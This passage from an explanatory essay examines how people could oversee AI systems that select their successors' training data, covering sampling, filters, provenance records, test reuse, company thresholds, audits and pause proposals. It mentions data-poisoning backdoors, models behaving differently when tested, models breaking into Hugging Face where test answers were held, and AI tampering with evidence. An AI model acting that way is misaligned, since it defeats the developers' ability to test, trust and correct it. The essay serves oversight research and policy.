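Reading a random sample is much quicker. If a share *s* of the documents is harmful, the chance that a sample of *n* documents includes at least one of them is

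$$1-(1-s)^n$$

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*s*. The table assumes documents of 1,000 words and a reader who recognises every harmful one.

| Share of documents that are harmful | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 working days |
| 1 in 620,000 | 1.9 million | More than 60 years |

The last row is roughly the proportion of poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model. A sample would quickly expose a system that had begun collecting a lot of malware, but it would almost certainly miss an attack like theirs.

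Another model can read everything and pass the suspicious documents to a person. Suppose the billion words are a million documents, 100 of them harmful, and the model flags 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. A person then has to read about 10,100 documents, which takes 84 working days. That is far less work than reading all million, but only about one in a hundred flagged documents is harmful, so the reader has to stay alert through many false alarms.

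Adding a second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two filters that each miss 1% of harmful documents would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But errors are often correlated, as Zhou found with a panel of judges from three model families. A filter for harmful content also can't stop subliminal learning, where the content is harmless.

### Where the material came from

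The simplest way to control sources is for people to approve a list of sites and databases and have the system select only from those. This keeps out an attacker who can publish a web page but can't get it onto a listed site. However, someone can alter a page after a reviewer has approved the site, and even the highest-voted answers on a reputable chemistry site made models somewhat misaligned in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. A short list also removes much of the benefit of self-directed acquisition, since the system can't discover sources that people didn't think to list.

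A provenance record makes a long list of documents easier to manage by giving each document's source, its collection date, the version of the rule that selected it, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so developers can check whether a stored document has changed since collection. If a publisher reports that attackers controlled its site for a week, developers can find every document collected from the site that week and every model trained on any of them.

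For generated text, the record should also name the model that wrote it and that model's base model. Subliminal learning seems to depend largely on whether teacher and student share a base, so this entry could reveal a risk that people couldn't find by reading the text. The record doesn't show whether a document is true or how it will affect the model trained on it. It is also only as reliable as the software that writes it, so that software should run where the agent can't change it.

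OpenAI cuts models off from the internet while they train. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it halts the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has got online, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. While cut off, a model can learn only from what people, or software they control, give it.

But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this containment as a safeguard for the research stage. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, the company relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. An agent that helped assemble the next model's training data would probably be at that later stage, so a monitor would have to notice its bad choices. OpenAI's new monitoring also takes about 20% extra compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

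### Reading the rule instead of the data

An hour spent reviewing a selection rule covers far more data than an hour spent reading documents, because one rule can choose a billion words. A programmer could review the best AutoData program in full, since it combined random selection with a few simple scores. A similar review might have caught the preference for detailed answers that made one coding system more willing to write malware.

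If the selection rule is a language model's judgement, people can't read it directly, but they can test it. They can give the model pairs of documents that differ in one respect and record which it selects. They can also compare what it selected with what was available. If texts on network security make up 0.1% of the pool and 2% of the selection, they are overrepresented 20-fold. There may be an innocent reason, but someone should investigate.

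Agents can write down their reasons for choosing data, as they did in ParetoRSI-Gym. This helps reviewers know where to look, though a stated reason may not be the real one. If a system can rewrite its own rule for choosing data, a sensible precaution is to freeze the rule during each round and have a person approve every revision. This is less work than approving every document, because there will be far fewer revisions.

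### Tracing behaviour back to its source

If a new model misbehaves, its developers will want to know which examples taught it to. Data attribution estimates this with the influence calculation from earlier, applied after training instead of before. Let *L* be the model's loss on an example of the bad behaviour, so that a lower loss makes the behaviour more likely. The score for document *d* is then

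$$I(d) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(d;\theta_t)$$

where the sum covers the training steps that used *d*. A large positive score suggests that the document made the behaviour more likely.

Scoring a document this way takes about as much compute as training on it again, so developers would use the provenance records to narrow the search, perhaps to the latest batch. Even then, they may not find any document that is clearly responsible. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a related method to models with up to 52 billion weights and found that typical behaviour didn't come from a handful of documents. To be sure that certain documents caused the problem, developers would have to retrain without them and see whether the behaviour goes away. Returning to the previous version of the model is quicker, if the developers kept it and noticed the problem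 in time.

### Testing an update before accepting it

A test of the finished model can detect harm from any source, including subliminal learning, if the harm affects something the test measures. For an independent audit, Chen and colleagues require held-out tasks and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development, so new questions marked by the old judge are not enough. A system may also recognise a test and behave differently, a possibility Google considers in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

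Reusing the same test many times lets useless changes through, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a system proposes eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and all 1,600 are useless. A test that wrongly passes 5% of them will pass about 80. The system also learns from its scores, so its later proposals gradually come to fit the particular questions in the test.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method designed to deal with both problems. It compares each proposed version with the current one on a single fixed set of test tasks, counting only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the new version is no better, it has at most an even chance of passing each of these, so it would pass 60 or more out of 100 by luck less than 3% of the time.

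REUSE then tells the system only which version it accepted, if any, and never the scores. The system can still adapt to those decisions, but there are only so many sequences of decisions, and the procedure allows for all of them. In round *t*, after *p* earlier acceptances and with *K* proposals per round, a useless change may pass with a probability of at most

$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

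Here α is the maximum allowed probability of one or more false acceptances in the whole run. The binomial coefficient counts the ways the *p* acceptances could be distributed among the earlier rounds. The power of *K* counts the possible combinations of winning proposals, including the choice in the current round.

With α at 5% and eight proposals per round, δ starts at 0.16%. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 in 10 million billion. The improvement needed to pass grows much more slowly than δ shrinks. If the two versions differ on a tenth of 10,000 test tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 percentage points to 2.7.

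Sun and colleagues tried it on a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed changes for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times. They counted an accepted change as a false acceptance if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives their results with a test set of 2,000 examples.

| How the system accepts changes | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final improvement (points) |
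|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Search that keeps a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Ordinary significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Significance test corrected for the number of comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The 20.7% error rate quoted earlier comes from the population search. Taking the highest score there led to the same final improvement as REUSE, so the false acceptances did little harm. An ordinary significance test already cut their rate to about 2%. With 10,000 test examples, the corrected test also made no false acceptances, and its final improvement was close to that of REUSE (6.90 points against 7.19). REUSE seems most useful when test examples are scarce.

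Its guarantee assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the work the system is meant to do, drawn independently of everything used in development. It also assumes that the system learns nothing from those tasks beyond the decisions. A system that gathers its own data could easily violate these assumptions by finding the test questions online or moving on to a subject the test doesn't cover. The models that broke into Hugging Face, which held answers to their test, would have violated them too.

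The guarantee also covers only the score being tested, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work. A developer could add a separate rule that no update may lower a safety score. The developer should compare each version with both its predecessor and the original approved model, because losses too small to detect in one round can add up.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for more safeguards once AI does enough of their research. Anthropic defines that threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI and Google DeepMind define it in the 2025 versions of their policies.

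| | Automation | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | It observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
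| Google DeepMind | AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

Doubling the rate is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for models that help researchers as much as if each had a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

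The details of these policies change often. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+* that Google added warning tiers in September below its critical levels for weapons and misalignment. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that Google lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither of the company's research thresholds. It gives a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one before the end of 2027.

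None of the definitions mentions control over training data. A system could choose all of its successor's training data without crossing any of these thresholds, as long as people still did much of the other research and progress kept its usual pace.

Once models pass the threshold, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with the constitution describing how Claude should behave. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage safety, for example by manipulating how their successors are trained. These are the most relevant commitments any of the three has made on self-chosen data. However, the AI searching the logs may have the same blind spots as the models it checks, and Anthropic warns that AI might by then be able to tamper with the evidence.

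### Who decides that a company has crossed its threshold?

Anthropic makes the decision about its own threshold, but it has let METR review its reasoning. In May, METR (2026) assessed a February report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

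The judgment was closer in the next report, in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relays the public version, in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

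Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is accurate but misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

That review appeared on 5 November, alongside METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra notes that, in the same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

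According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, but doesn't oblige it to stop. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. Stronger measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't promise to follow them on its own.

Outside reviewers have gained some independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic removed nothing. For the redacted November assessment, METR could at least disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material.

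### Laws and agreements

The European Union has the most direct rule on training data. Its AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's 2025 template asks for the main data sets, the web domains that supplied the most text, and information about synthetic data. The summary would show if a company had begun to rely heavily on generated text, but not which documents the system picked or why. A company may also never have to publish a summary for a model it uses only internally to build the next one.

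Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later under the accord, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. If the standards covered provenance records and selection rules, auditors could look at the parts of the data selection process that a public summary leaves out.

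In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office sets out Andy Burnham's proposal for an international principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

The principle of human control is hard to object to, but much depends on what counts as control. Someone who can switch a system off controls whether it runs, but not what it learns. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop", which could mean anything from approving each batch of data to reading a monthly report.

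### Should developers slow down or pause?

One argument for slowing down is that checking data takes human time. If self-chosen data triples every year while the number of reviewers grows by half, the share they can check halves every year. Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. It thinks an effective slowdown would probably be good because society and alignment research would have time to catch up.

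Many people who build these systems want at least the option of slowing their development. More than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, lists OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders among the signatories, but no chief executives.

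Anthropic expects it would slow or pause AI development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Several well-resourced laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic points out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but building the trust and infrastructure to do so took decades.

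Self-directed learning makes verification even harder. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a large training run needs. But Recursa's agents improved by editing their notes while the model's weights stayed the same, which from outside would look like ordinary use of a model. A developer could also use a pause to select better data and get more out of its next permitted run. A pause on large training runs would remove one important source of progress, but developers could still make progress in these two ways.

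The usual objection to a slowdown is that it helps whoever ignores it. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That fear is reasonable, but if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to set conditions for stopping that may never be met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's securities filing as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals without it.

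OpenAI's recent behaviour suggests that a company can pause for a while even if its competitors don't. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of the company's model development to new safeguards, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its coming model Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later said that it had put the training and testing of its strongest models on hold while it worked on safety, and that this had weakened its competitive position somewhat. But OpenAI chose this pause and could end it at any time.

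A pause could also make later progress faster. If the supply of chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers would restart with four times the compute. Under Greenblatt's exponents, that alone would make software progress about 1.9 times as fast as when they stopped. Safety researchers would gain two years but then face a faster race, unless the agreement also limited chips. A pause would delay benefits too, such as new medicines.

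OpenAI has proposed a step short of a general pause, in which developers would agree on a series of capability limits. Before crossing each limit, they would show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI hasn't said where the limits should be or how developers would pass the check. A similar rule for self-chosen data could require records of where the data came from, a log of every change to the selection rule, and tests on tasks the system has never seen. Evaluators working inside a company could check these much more easily than outsiders could find a hidden training run, but only in companies and countries that let them in.
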